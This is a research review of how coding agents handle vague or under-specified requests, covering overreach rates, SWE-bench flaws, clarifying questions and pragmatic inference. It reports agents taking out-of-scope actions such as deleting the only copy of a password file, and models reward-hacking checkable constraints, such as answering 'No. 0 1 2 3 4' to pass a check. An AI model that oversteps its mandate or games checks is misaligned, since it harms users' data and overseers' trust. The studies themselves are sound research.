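Qu and colleagues ran 76 such tasks with and without the paragraph. The share of runs with an out-of-scope action rose from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. It rose from 0.0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6, another company's model running inside Claude Code.

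Removing the paragraph removes information, so this is under-specification rather than sensitivity to wording. The effect also depends on the choice of tasks, and Qu and colleagues picked the 76 tasks by hand. In a broader set that also varied the files, prompt style and other details, removing the statement of scope raised GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points.

The software around the model had a larger effect. Over 500 tasks, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code with permission checks off, and in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, an agent that asks before continuing. When a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of the automatic verdicts of overreach were wrong, and all of these errors were in one type of task.

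A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), found overreach in 19.51% of harmless tasks across four agents and five models. The method concentrates its runs on the kinds of task that provoke overreach most often, so this figure doesn't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

### How one model can be too literal and too eager

The purpose of an instruction can extend or limit what its words cover. In the example of the customer and supplier lists, the purpose extends the rule about capital letters to the suppliers. The same developer might then ask the agent to refactor the sorting code, and later ask again. The purpose of that request is to make the code easy to maintain, which limits how much the agent should change, because after one good pass there is nothing useful left to do. A model that relies on the words alone will get both cases wrong. It will leave the suppliers in the wrong order, which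 looks like doing too little, and turn a two-line sort into a set of classes, which looks like doing too much.

Endless refactoring can therefore be a form of literal reading. The results for old bug reports support this, since the words "edit the codebase" raised GPT-5.4 mini's needless edits by 24 points and permission to change nothing lowered them by 28. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says reads instructions literally, resumed refactoring when the user repeated the request. This doesn't prove that one habit causes both problems, because Anthropic reports the most literal reading at low effort, but Jiang and colleagues ran the model at high effort.

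An agent that deletes a password file, or changes how a function treats inputs not mentioned in the bug report, is filling a gap in the request with a generous guess about what would help, so literal reading can't explain these actions. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) judges such actions against the user's "effective mandate", meaning what a reasonable user would think they had authorised. Each of the ten refactorings falls within that mandate because the user asked for it, but deleting the only copy of the passwords falls outside it.

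The two problems therefore need different remedies. An agent that paid more attention to the purpose of refactoring would stop sooner. In the untidy folder, the same attention could do harm, because an agent that infers that the user wants the folder tidy has one more reason to delete `.env.old`. Setting an explicit limit, as OpenAI and Anthropic recommend, or having the agent ask the user is safer there.

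Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that training is another cause. Training tasks for coding agents almost always require a change, so models may learn that finishing without one counts as failure. The researchers didn't test this by training a model on tasks where nothing needs changing. Telling the agent that it could report the bug as gone helped a lot, which fits their idea, but a model that takes instructions literally would respond to that sentence in the same way.

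A definite end point is probably more useful to a developer than general advice to hold back, which can also make an agent leave real bugs alone. With an instruction like "Split any function longer than 40 lines, then stop", the agent can check whether it is done. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, the same three models left the correct pull requests untouched in all 75 runs where an external checker reported to them that there was nothing to fix.

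## Vague bug reports: whether the agent asks or guesses

A bug report gives a coding agent a definite goal but often leaves out facts the agent needs to reach it. The agent can ask the user for those facts or guess. The best-known benchmark of bug reports allows only guessing, and reviewers have found tasks in it that even an excellent programmer would probably fail.

### Requirements that appear only in the tests

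In 2024, OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how much the report left out, and separately on how likely the hidden tests were to reject a valid repair. OpenAI discarded any task that received even one rating of 2 or 3. By that standard, 38.3% of the reports were under-specified and 61.1% of the tasks had unfair tests. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks in all, which it says was probably too many, and drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

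One of the original tasks comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function accepts a setting called `copy` and then ignores it, and asked whether they had missed something. A programmer could make the setting work, remove it or explain it in the documentation, but the hidden test passes only if the code gives a warning in the maintainers' exact words. The warning must say that `copy` is unused, has been deprecated since version 0.22 and will no longer be supported in 0.24. The maintainers chose those words while discussing the fix, and the agent can't see that discussion. Asking the user wouldn't have helped, since the user was asking what the maintainers intended.

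The stricter selection didn't remove all such tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, tests for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function named `get_annotation` that isn't mentioned in the bug report, so a correct repair that uses another name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour missing from the description. One task describes a single bug in the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests come from a repair that fixed three.

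The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found hard. It amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark is flawed. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were invalid.

Some models pass the faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. A model that seems to guess correctly what the user wants may therefore be recalling what the developers did. OpenAI switched to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but stopped recommending it after finding that about 30% of its tasks were broken too (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

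### Questions about short functions

HumanEvalComm (Wu and Fard, 2025) makes HumanEval problems ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete and checks whether models ask useful questions about them. Orchid (2026) measures how ambiguity affects the code models write for single functions. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes Orchid as distinguishing between ambiguous words, ambiguous sentence structure, ambiguous meaning and vagueness.

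Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, also measured how quickly agents get their answers. GPT-4o rewrote 750 problems, 150 from HumanEval and 600 from LiveCodeBench, in three ways each:

- **Missing goal:** the description keeps the context but drops the objective.
- **Missing premises:** it drops technical constraints, such as the sort order.
- **Ambiguous terminology:** it replaces a precise term with a vague one, such as "clean up".

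A script plays the user. If the agent asks about the order, for instance, the script replies "Sort it descending." For each missing premise *p* that an agent recovers, Li and colleagues note the turn of the conversation in which it did so. With *R* as the set of recovered premises, the average turns to clarify are

$$\text{ATC} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{p \in R} \text{Turn}(p)$$

An agent that asks about sort order, ties and capital letters in one message can score 1. If it spreads the same questions over three messages, it scores (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2.

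Of the 11 agents, GPT-5-Coder did best, recovering 95% of the missing premises with an ATC of 1.49. Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93% with an ATC of 1.90, and Qwen2.5-Coder 64% with 2.40. Li and colleagues attribute GPT-5-Coder's efficiency to its habit of asking several questions in one message. But Zitnik Lab's *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* reports that on logic problems, with the same total number of questions, models more often obtained everything they needed if they read each answer before asking again. A low ATC saves the user time, but it doesn't necessarily mean the agent asked better questions.

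ClarEval also found that all 11 agents' questions touched on a smaller share of the user's main intentions in a conversation than in a single reply. On this measure, called key question coverage, GPT-5 running in Aider, a code-editing tool, fell from 83% to 38%. The drop is hard to explain because, by definition, extra turns can only add to coverage. Agents may have started coding sooner when they could converse, or the scripts may have steered them away from those intentions.

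In the study, GPT-4o passed 8.94% of the ambiguous tasks, and 89.02% after the researchers supplied the missing information without the model asking for it. The first score is low partly because reviewers had checked that each task was unsolvable without assumptions. Deleting a single requirement from HumanEval problems lowered models' scores by about 12 points, compared with the 80-point gap here.

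Li and colleagues call vague terms the hardest kind of ambiguity because GPT-4o passed only 6.71% of those tasks, compared with 9.76% for missing goals and 10.37% for missing premises. These percentages match 11, 16 and 17 successes out of HumanEval's 164 problems, so the differences could easily be due to chance. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*, a June 2026 blog post, suggests a line for AGENTS.md telling the agent that guessing fails on 91% of ambiguous tasks, but that figure doesn't hold for ordinary bug reports.

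### Questions about real bug reports

An agent that could only guess still repaired more than half the bugs when given shortened bug reports from SWE-bench Verified. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, compared it with two designs that could ask. In one, a single agent wrote the code and decided when it lacked information. In the other, a separate "intent agent" read the history of the work and looked for missing information while the main agent edited the code. The table gives the share of bugs repaired, as reported in *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026).

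| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortened report, no questions | 54.8% | not given |
| One agent that can ask | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Two agents, one looking for gaps | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Full report | 70.4% | 72.8% |

With two agents, Sonnet 4.5 recovered 14.6 of the 15.6 points it had lost. It asked questions on 344 of the 500 tasks, averaging three per task. On the other 156, it fixed 120 bugs, while the agent that could only guess fixed 121. By subtraction, asking raised the number of fixes on the 344 tasks from 153 to 227, or from 44% to 66%. The agent was therefore good at identifying tasks that didn't need a question.

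Kimi K2.6 asked questions about 87% of the tasks, nearly nine per task, and got the same score. The timing of questions may matter more than their number. When Sonnet 4.5 worked as a single agent, 44% of its questions came late in the task, when it had probably already committed to an approach. With two agents, 85% came in the early and middle stages.

These scores may understate how much asking helps with new bugs. The frontier models that OpenAI tested could recall parts of SWE-bench Verified. If Sonnet 4.5 could too, it may have filled some gaps from memory, which it couldn't do for a new bug.

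Other experiments found a much larger gap. Scale Labs reports that agents with full information solved 80–90% of its tasks within three attempts, while agents with partial information and a tool for asking a human solved about 30% at most. It calls the missing ability "selective escalation", which means recognising that a fact is missing from the available material and asking before going on. *CONTRA* (2026) also found that agents left to decide for themselves often fail to ask necessary questions. Its method collects many possible questions, then discards the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, this method achieved the best balance of precision and recall for agents built on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

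### Which missing facts matter

An agent that can ask only a few questions has to choose them well. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) used OpenAI reviewers' comments on 112 badly under-specified reports to sort the missing information into six categories: error information, expected behaviour, implementation details, external references, reproduction steps, and software versions. They then had GPT-5 rewrite reports from SWE-bench Verified to omit some of this information. An agent running Seed OSS 36B, an open model from ByteDance, repaired 23.7% of the bugs on 700 rewritten reports, compared with 43.8% on the full reports.

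They used Shapley values to divide the loss among the categories. A category's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across every possible order of adding the categories. In a hypothetical case, the predicted success rate is 24% with neither the error message nor the expected behaviour, 36% with only the error message, 30% with only the expected behaviour, and 44% with both. The error message adds 12 points if it is added first and 14 if it is added second, so its value is 13. The expected behaviour adds 6 points if first and 8 if second, so its value is 7. The two values sum to the full 20-point difference between having neither and having both.

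In the experiment, error information had the largest average effect (0.183), followed by implementation details (0.098). Expected behaviour had an average effect of 0.057. The confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking is tentative. The averages also leave out the sign of each effect, so they measure how strongly a category influenced the prediction but not in which direction.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues stress that the information users omit most often isn't the information that matters most, but their figures are inconsistent. In the text, expected behaviour is missing from 65% of the 112 reports and error information from 33%, while the table has these figures reversed. If the table is correct, users most often omit error information, which is also what the agent needs most.

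A question is also useless if the user can't answer it. The researchers count a question as answerable if the answer is in the full report but missing from the shortened one. Answerable questions tend to be about something the user can see or copy, such as "Which Python version?" or "Share the stack trace" (the list of function calls that led to a crash). Most people who report bugs couldn't answer "What is the middleware execution order?"

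They then trained a small Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, called CLARITI, to ask questions before the coding agent starts. It first learned from 3,000 examples and then practised on 1,000 reports, earning a reward for each set of questions:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(r_{\text{non-redundancy}} + r_{\text{diversity}} + r_{\text{answerability}} + r_{\text{relevance}}\right)$$

The first term is the share of questions that the bug report hasn't already answered. Diversity penalises repetitive and generic questions, answerability is the share of questions that the user could answer, and relevance weights each question by the importance of its category. The training program checks the terms in that order, and a set of questions that fails any check gets no reward. Otherwise the model could score well on answerability by asking for facts already in the bug report.

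The table shows the results on 250 shortened reports, with answers taken from the full versions.

| Who asks | Bugs repaired | Questions per report | Answerable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| Nobody, full report | 41.6% | 0 | |

CLARITI and GPT-5 are effectively tied, with a difference of three repairs, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. The paper describes CLARITI's score as 88% of what the agent achieves with full reports, but that figure includes bugs the agent would have repaired without asking. Shortening the reports lowered the agent's score by 19.2 points, and CLARITI's questions recovered 14.4 of those points, or 75%.

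One user reported unwanted spaces in a PDF. GPT-5 asked for the typesetting code behind the PDF and asked whether the spaces were explicit or came from the program's stretchable gaps. CLARITI asked for screenshots, a short example and the software versions, all of which were available in the full report.

Even so, only 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable, so it obtained about one useful answer per report. Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that unanswerable questions do active harm, because a version trained without the answerability reward repaired only 24.4% of the bugs. Their results show only that such questions waste the user's effort, since 24.4% is still slightly more than with no questions, and GPT-5 nano repaired 29.6% with about the same share of answerable questions.

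### Questions about whole projects

A request to build an entire program leaves out far more than a bug report does. ICAE-Bench contains 480 open-source projects in 12 programming languages. Peng and colleagues reduced a detailed description of each project, averaging 6,764 tokens, to a vague request of about 276 tokens. The agent can ask a simulated user up to 16 questions. This user is a DeepSeek model that may return only prepared answers and covers at most three points at a time. Hidden test cases then compare the program's output with that of the original project.

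Six models worked inside Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.8 asked about 13 questions per project and passed 38.2% of the test cases. GPT-5.5 asked about 12 and passed 37.2%, although it uncovered more of the hidden requirements (74% versus 70%). No model passed every test case on more than 13 of the 480 projects.

Peng and colleagues report no run without questions, but on the 50 smallest projects they removed the need to retrieve answers by attaching every prepared answer to the vague request. Four of the six models still did worse than with the original description, which contains the same requirements in a coherent document. An agent therefore has to organise the answers as well as retrieve them, and remember them while it writes thousands of lines of code.

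On the same 50 projects, they varied the limit on questions for GLM-5.1, a Chinese model.

| Limit | Hidden requirements uncovered | Test cases passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 questions | 57.9% | 22.9% |
| 16 questions | 63.8% | 37.4% |
| 24 questions | 71.4% | 34.4% |

Raising the question limit from 8 to 16 helped a lot. Raising it to 24 uncovered more requirements but didn't improve the program, though the three-point drop may be chance with only 50 projects. The vague requests leave a little over 20 details open on average, and each answer can settle up to three, so 16 questions should be enough. With a limit of 24, a larger share of the questions matched no prepared answer (32%, up from 28%), and the agent had more fragments to fit together.

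### When a question is worth its cost

An agent should ask when the expected loss from guessing exceeds the cost of interrupting the user. Suppose a bug report reads, "Customers appear twice in the list." The agent could hide the repeated entries on the screen or merge the duplicate records in the database. Let *p* be the chance that its best guess is wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong guess, *q* the chance that the user can answer, and *c* the cost of a question. If an answer settles the matter, the agent should ask when

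$$q \, p \, L > c$$

Suppose the agent is 80% sure the user wants the entries hidden, a wrong guess leads to an hour of rework, and asking takes five minutes. If the user certainly knows the answer, asking avoids 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes of rework on average, so the agent should ask. If the user can answer only a third of the time, asking avoids just four minutes of rework on average, less than the five it takes, so the agent should guess.

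The time needed to repair a mistake can matter more than the agent's confidence. Merging the wrong customer records might take two working days, or 960 minutes, to repair. The agent should ask before merging even if it is 99% sure, because the expected repair time of 0.01 × 960 = 9.6 minutes is still longer than the five minutes it takes to ask.

The same rule explains why asking more questions eventually stops being worthwhile. A sensible agent asks the most useful question first, which leaves questions where a wrong guess is less likely or easier to fix. If the user wants the entries hidden, it may still be unclear which of two spellings of a name to show. With a 30% chance of error and ten minutes to correct it, asking would save three minutes on average but take five. Later questions are also less likely to get an answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that as the number of questions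 rose, the share that could be answered fell and the success rate levelled off.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simpler version of the rule. At each step, the agent rates its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1, and its prompt requires it to ask if the rating reaches a set threshold. A rating of 0.5 means that the user probably has a preference they did not state. This is easy to add to any agent, but a fixed threshold does not account for how serious a mistake would be. In the example, the right threshold is about 8% for hiding the entries (5/60) and 0.5% for merging the records (5/960). A model's rating may also be inaccurate as a probability.

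Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, hypothesize that how precise a specification needs to be depends on ambiguity, impact, irreversibility and how easily someone can verify the result. They offer no data to support this. In the formula, ambiguity raises *p*, while impact and irreversibility raise *L*. Easy verification lowers *L* because the user notices a wrong guess sooner.

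Current agents don't seem to weigh the stakes much. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on 69 families of under-specified tasks in running and deploying software. It varied how clear the intent was, how clearly the request identified its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. Unclear targets were the main reason agents acted on the wrong thing. Cues about possible damage had only a weak effect, although they should matter as much as ambiguity according to the formula.

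The experiments on bug reports allow a rough estimate of how much of the user's time each extra repair takes. Sonnet 4.5, with an intent agent, asked 2.1 questions per task over all 500 tasks and repaired 14.6 more bugs per hundred, or one more for every 14 questions. CLARITI needed about 21 questions per extra repair and GPT-5 about 39. At five minutes a question, each extra repair takes 70 minutes of the user's time with Sonnet 4.5 and more than three hours with GPT-5. Sending several questions in one message would reduce the burden on the user, because much of it comes from being interrupted.

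### Simulated users who know the answers

The success rates in these experiments don't account for that burden. A simulated user replies at once, never loses patience and usually has the missing information. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) gave GPT-4o the full bug report and had it play the user, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues did much the same with GPT-5. The researchers created the gaps by removing text from a complete report, so someone must have known every missing fact when the report was written.

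Real bug reports often have gaps because nobody knows the answer yet. The scikit-learn user, for example, couldn't have supplied the wording of a warning that the maintainers hadn't agreed on. A real user may also misremember a version number or confidently give a wrong answer, and asking can then leave the agent worse off than guessing. In the formula, the experiments set *q* close to 1 for the facts that matter and *c* to zero, and both choices make asking look better.

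The simulation may be too pessimistic about some users. It counts a question as unanswerable if the full report lacks the answer, but a user who can run the program again may be able to find out. Beginners might also benefit from being asked. The student in StudentEval who never mentioned rounding could see the expected total on the screen, and a question about decimal places would probably have solved the problem.

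### Alternatives to asking

Much of what a bug report leaves out can be found in the project. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to each project so they could separate true under-specification from ambiguity that nearby code and conventions resolve. A coding agent can check the project in the same way before asking the user. If a report doesn't say whether a list should hide duplicate customers, but every other list in the program does, the agent can hide them here too without asking, as long as the existing code isn't out of date.

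The agent can also choose an interpretation, state it and carry on. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) suggests telling the model to keep a file of implementation notes. When an unexpected case forces it to depart from the plan, it should "pick the conservative option", record the decision and continue. The user can then review a short list of guesses instead of finding them in the code. This suits a long unattended job, in which a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra might otherwise stop to wait for confirmation. It is a poor choice for irreversible actions, such as merging customer records, because the user can't undo a wrong guess after reading about it in the notes.

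Anthropic's guide suggests making other decisions at the start of the job. The user can ask the model to interview them one question at a time, prioritising questions whose answers would change the program's architecture. Or the model can write a plan that begins with the decisions the user is most likely to change, such as how the program stores its data. For matters of taste, it can build several quick prototypes, since people often recognise what they want only when they see it.

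Examples and tests can similarly clarify how the code should behave. To find out how to order customers with the same last name, the agent can propose an example instead of asking an open question: "Ana Garcia joined in 2019 and Luis Garcia in 2021, so Ana comes first." The user only has to confirm or correct the example, which the agent can then turn into a test and run after every change.

In ICAE-Bench, Peng and colleagues put example tests into the workspace as ready-to-run files, although the agent could already get the same examples by asking. GLM-5.1's score rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, and it also did better on cases that weren't in the files. It uncovered slightly fewer requirements than it did without the files, so extra information about the requirements doesn't explain the gain. The files let the agent check its work. They also showed it the exact input and output formats, which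 may account for part of the improvement.

A test captures the user's intent only for the cases it includes. Without the files, Opus 4.8 passed 48.5% of the cases that served as examples in the full descriptions but only 35.5% of those designed to probe difficult inputs. Tests can also be too specific. The hidden test would have shown the scikit-learn agent exactly what to write, but few users care about a warning's exact wording. An agent that proposes tests should therefore ask the user to confirm that a warning should appear, without specifying its wording.

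## Why a model follows the words and misses the purpose

The cases so far suggest four reasons why a model might follow the words of a request and miss its purpose. The prompt may lack facts that a colleague would know. Training may have rewarded following instructions literally. A familiar phrase may trigger a memorised solution, or the model may rank one input above another. All four can be true at once, but each would need a different fix.

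### What listeners add to the words

People leave things out because they expect listeners to fill them in. The philosopher Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained how listeners do this. He assumed that conversation is usually cooperative, so each speaker contributes what its purpose requires at that point. This gives four groups of maxims:

- **Quantity:** give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
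- **Quality:** don't say what you believe to be false or have no evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly.

When a speaker's words seem to break a maxim, the listener looks for something the speaker could have meant that would follow the maxim. Grice called this unstated meaning an implicature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) repeats his example of a driver who is low on petrol and is told there is a station around the corner. The remark would be irrelevant if the station were closed, so the driver infers that it is open.

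Now suppose a developer writes, "Add phone numbers to the customer list. There's a formatter in `utils.py`." The second sentence only gives the location of some code. A colleague would reason roughly like this:

1. We both want the phone numbers in the list, and we both know it.
2. The formatter would be irrelevant if I were meant to ignore it.
3. The developer could have told me not to use it, and didn't.
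4. So I should format the numbers with it.

The developer can cancel this inference without contradiction by adding "but don't use it, because it drops the country code". Adding "but there is no formatter in `utils.py`" would contradict the original statement.

Grice applied the same maxims to practical help. Someone who is mending a car and needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. A model gives too little help if it ignores capitalization when sorting customers but not when sorting suppliers. Codex CLI gave too much when it rewrote nine files to add one feature.

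According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the account covers only situations in which both sides share a goal and know that they do. A coding agent with no information about why a company wants its customers sorted can't take the first step, however well it handles the others. A wrong program can therefore result from either poor reasoning or missing information about the goal.

### Whether language models draw these inferences

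Early tests of whether language models can infer implied meaning gave mixed results. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) lists Hu and colleagues (2023) among the studies that found this ability and Ruis and colleagues (2023) among those that found significant gaps. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) reports that some leading models had come close to human performance on selected tests, while smaller models often still read literally.

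In most of these tests, the model had to choose or explain the intended meaning. Bila and colleagues instead had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro act on it by building structures out of coloured blocks. A typical instruction asks for a stack of three green blocks and then for "a yellow stack" beside it, without giving the height. The reader would naturally infer that the yellow stack should be as tall as the green one. One speaker, called Pragmatic Pia, always left out details in this way. Without seeing any examples beforehand, GPT-5.1 made the expected inference from her instructions 98% of the time, Claude 92.4% and Gemini 88.8%. Models that are now about a year old can therefore infer a simple missing detail when the information they need is in an adjacent sentence.

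Reasoning seems to help with harder cases. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (2026) describes a system in which a language model first checks which of Grice's maxims a remark seems to break, then generates interpretations that would explain why. Its interpretations matched people's better than those the model produced in a single pass, though the difference was small with GPT-4o. A version based on other, intuitive assumptions did about as well, so the benefit may not depend on Grice's maxims. In *Understand the Implication* (2025), training models on written-out reasoning also made them better at recovering implied meanings. These results fit Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.8 reads most literally at low effort.

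### Facts the model could have found

In a software project, the missing fact may be in a log file rather than in the previous sentence. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100 real sessions with coding agents and found that 56% of users' first instructions omitted something the project turned out to need. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project.

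They then built 64 software and research tasks in which the user doesn't know all the requirements. In one, checkout keeps timing out and the user writes, "Add a retry module to pay again." The logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the reply got lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. Each task has five requirements that the agent can discover by reading files or running code, and the opening instruction covers at most two of them.

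Liu and colleagues tried two prompts with this instruction. In one, they told the agent to treat the instruction as the complete specification, and in the other, as evidence of what the user needs. For comparison, they also gave the agents all the requirements. The table shows the share of requirements that four of the 12 models met at the first attempt.

| Model | Instruction as specification | Instruction as evidence | All requirements given |
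| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 31.9% | 48.8% | 88.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 34.7% | 68.8% | 92.2% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 47.5% | 69.4% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 50.3% | 66.3% | 94.4% |

The second prompt raised the scores of the eight strongest models by 16 to 34 points, so they could find more of the requirements than they did when told to infer nothing. They still met far fewer than when they had the full list. The experiment doesn't show how literally the models behave by default, because neither prompt was neutral. Having some of the models write a plan first didn't reliably help. Kimi-K3's score fell from 68.8% to 55.3%, because agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

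Missing knowledge explains the results for deleted requirements, beginners' prompts and shortened bug reports, where supplying the missing fact usually fixed the program. It doesn't explain why a model refactors a clean program for the tenth time, or why agents follow an outdated instruction file when they have usually read the code that contradicts it.

### Rewards that a program can check

A program can easily check whether an answer has fewer than 100 words, but not whether it is a good answer. Companies and researchers therefore often measure instruction following with constraints that a program can check, and some also use them as rewards in training. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) created 58 such constraints for the IFBench benchmark and trained models on a separate set. After this training, one 8-billion-parameter model improved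 from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Models trained this way tend to prioritize the constraint when asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, whereas many other models prioritize the recipe.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, explain this with Bayes' rule. For a request *x*, constraints *c* and a response *y*,

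$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid x, y)\; p(y \mid x)$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the response fits the constraints. The second measures how likely the response is as an answer to the request alone. A reward based on checkable constraints covers only the first factor. Suppose the request is "Sort the customers by last name, in at most three lines of code" and the checking program counts lines. A single line that returns the list unsorted would then earn the full reward.

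Frontier models sometimes follow the words of an instruction but miss its purpose. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one question well, but when the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed the check. The judges' average rating fell from 9.33 to 2.00 out of 10.

Yoon and colleagues trained three small models in a total of five set-ups. Rewarding only constraint satisfaction raised the average IFBench score from 27.0 to 44.9 but lowered the average quality rating from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality also fell by 1.26 points on answers that had met the constraints before training, so satisfying harder constraints doesn't fully explain the decline. They then added a bonus for responses that remained plausible answers to the request without its constraints. With the bonus, the IFBench score still rose from 27.0 to 34.6, and quality was 4.59. The models and training data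 were the same, so the reward caused the difference.

This is the best causal evidence for the training explanation, but the models had at most 8 billion parameters and most of the requests weren't for code. For larger models, Yoon and colleagues found only a correlation between higher constraint scores and worse answers. It is unknown whether rewards of this kind made GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.8 more literal. Developers can also avoid relying on checkable constraints alone, as in *VerIF* (2025), which uses code to check constraints such as length and a reasoning model to judge the ones that code can't.

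The same experiment offers some evidence on reasoning. Two of the models, both from the Qwen3 family, can answer with or without "thinking" first. Constraint-only training lowered quality on IFBench in both modes. The table shows the share of tasks passed on AdvancedIF, a benchmark with broader criteria.

| Model and mode | Before training | After constraint-only training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7B, no thinking | 18.1% | 12.4% |
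| 1.7B, thinking | 23.9% | 23.6% |
| 4B, no thinking | 30.9% | 29.0% |
| 4B, thinking | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Models scored higher with thinking even before this training, and those that used thinking lost little or even improved after it. Thinking may have helped them consider the whole request. But Yoon and colleagues trained the 4B model for less time in thinking mode, which could explain part of its advantage in that mode.

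### Finishing instead of stopping

Rewards for passing tests could also discourage an agent from stopping to ask for clarification. Suppose a training task gives 1 point if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, and a bug report has two equally likely readings. An agent that guesses earns 0.5 points on average. If it stops to ask and nobody answers, it earns 0.

That is only an argument, as is Gloaguen and colleagues' suggestion that agents make needless edits because their training tasks nearly always required a change. One could test their suggestion by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, but with a fifth of the bugs already fixed for one copy, which is rewarded for leaving that code alone. If the suggestion is right, that copy should make fewer needless edits on new projects than the other, even when the prompt doesn't say that making no change is acceptable.

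Some evidence suggests that any such habit is weak. In a trial version of the block game, where questions carried no penalty, the models asked about almost every incomplete instruction. The prompt had told them they could ask, which may have helped, just as permission to change nothing helped with outdated bug reports. Training incentives are consistent with the literal reading by models of 2025 and 2026 and with the endless refactoring, but they don't explain why swapping in a synonym can turn a correct program into a wrong one.

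### Familiar phrases and ranked inputs

Memorised solutions could explain some of those changes. If a phrase or function name cues a memorised solution, it should help when that solution is right and hurt when it is wrong. This makes results on old benchmarks hard to interpret. Akli and colleagues cite earlier work that found 8–18% of HumanEval in training data, so removing words from those tasks may remove a cue to the right answer as well as a requirement.

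Memorised cues can't easily explain what agents do with outdated instruction files, because each convention appeared in the file for some projects and in the code for others. The ranking of inputs is a more plausible explanation for that behaviour, but it explains little about short programming tasks, where the whole task arrives in one user message.

Ranking can be only part of the explanation, even for instruction files. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) measured compliance with individual instructions in such files and found that it was strongly bimodal and differed sharply even between instructions of the same category. Lines in the same file have the same rank, so something else must determine which ones an agent follows.

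### Knowing the purpose without acting on it

A model that follows the words of a request but not its purpose may have failed to infer the purpose, or may have inferred it and not acted on it. Both failures can produce the same program, so researchers need other evidence of whether the model inferred the purpose.

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied the internal activations of six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models received messages in which a sender presented something they had made, such as a birdhouse. Some senders said they were proud of it and others asked for blunt criticism, but the messages all ended the same way. Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations just before each reply. On wordings it hadn't seen, the probe identified what the sender wanted in all six models, while a classifier that only counted words did no better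 than chance.

Three of the models nevertheless offered unwanted feedback to 35–43% of the senders who only wanted recognition. Kwon then used a technique called steering, which shifted the models' internal numbers in a direction associated with wanting recognition, and the share fell to between 2% and 15%. The models had the relevant information but weren't using it. It is not so surprising that they had it, because the senders had made their wishes fairly plain. But when only the context implied the wish, as with a present for the sender's mother, the probe was still right 87–95% of the time, compared with 65% for the word counter.

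Bila and colleagues found a similar gap between judgement and action in larger models. Their second speaker, Literal Lisa, leaves out as much as Pia does, but the usual inference is right for only 4 of her 12 incomplete instructions. In one version of the game, models rated their confidence on a four-point scale after each structure. GPT-5.1's ratings were 0.6 points lower for Lisa's incomplete instructions than for Pia's.

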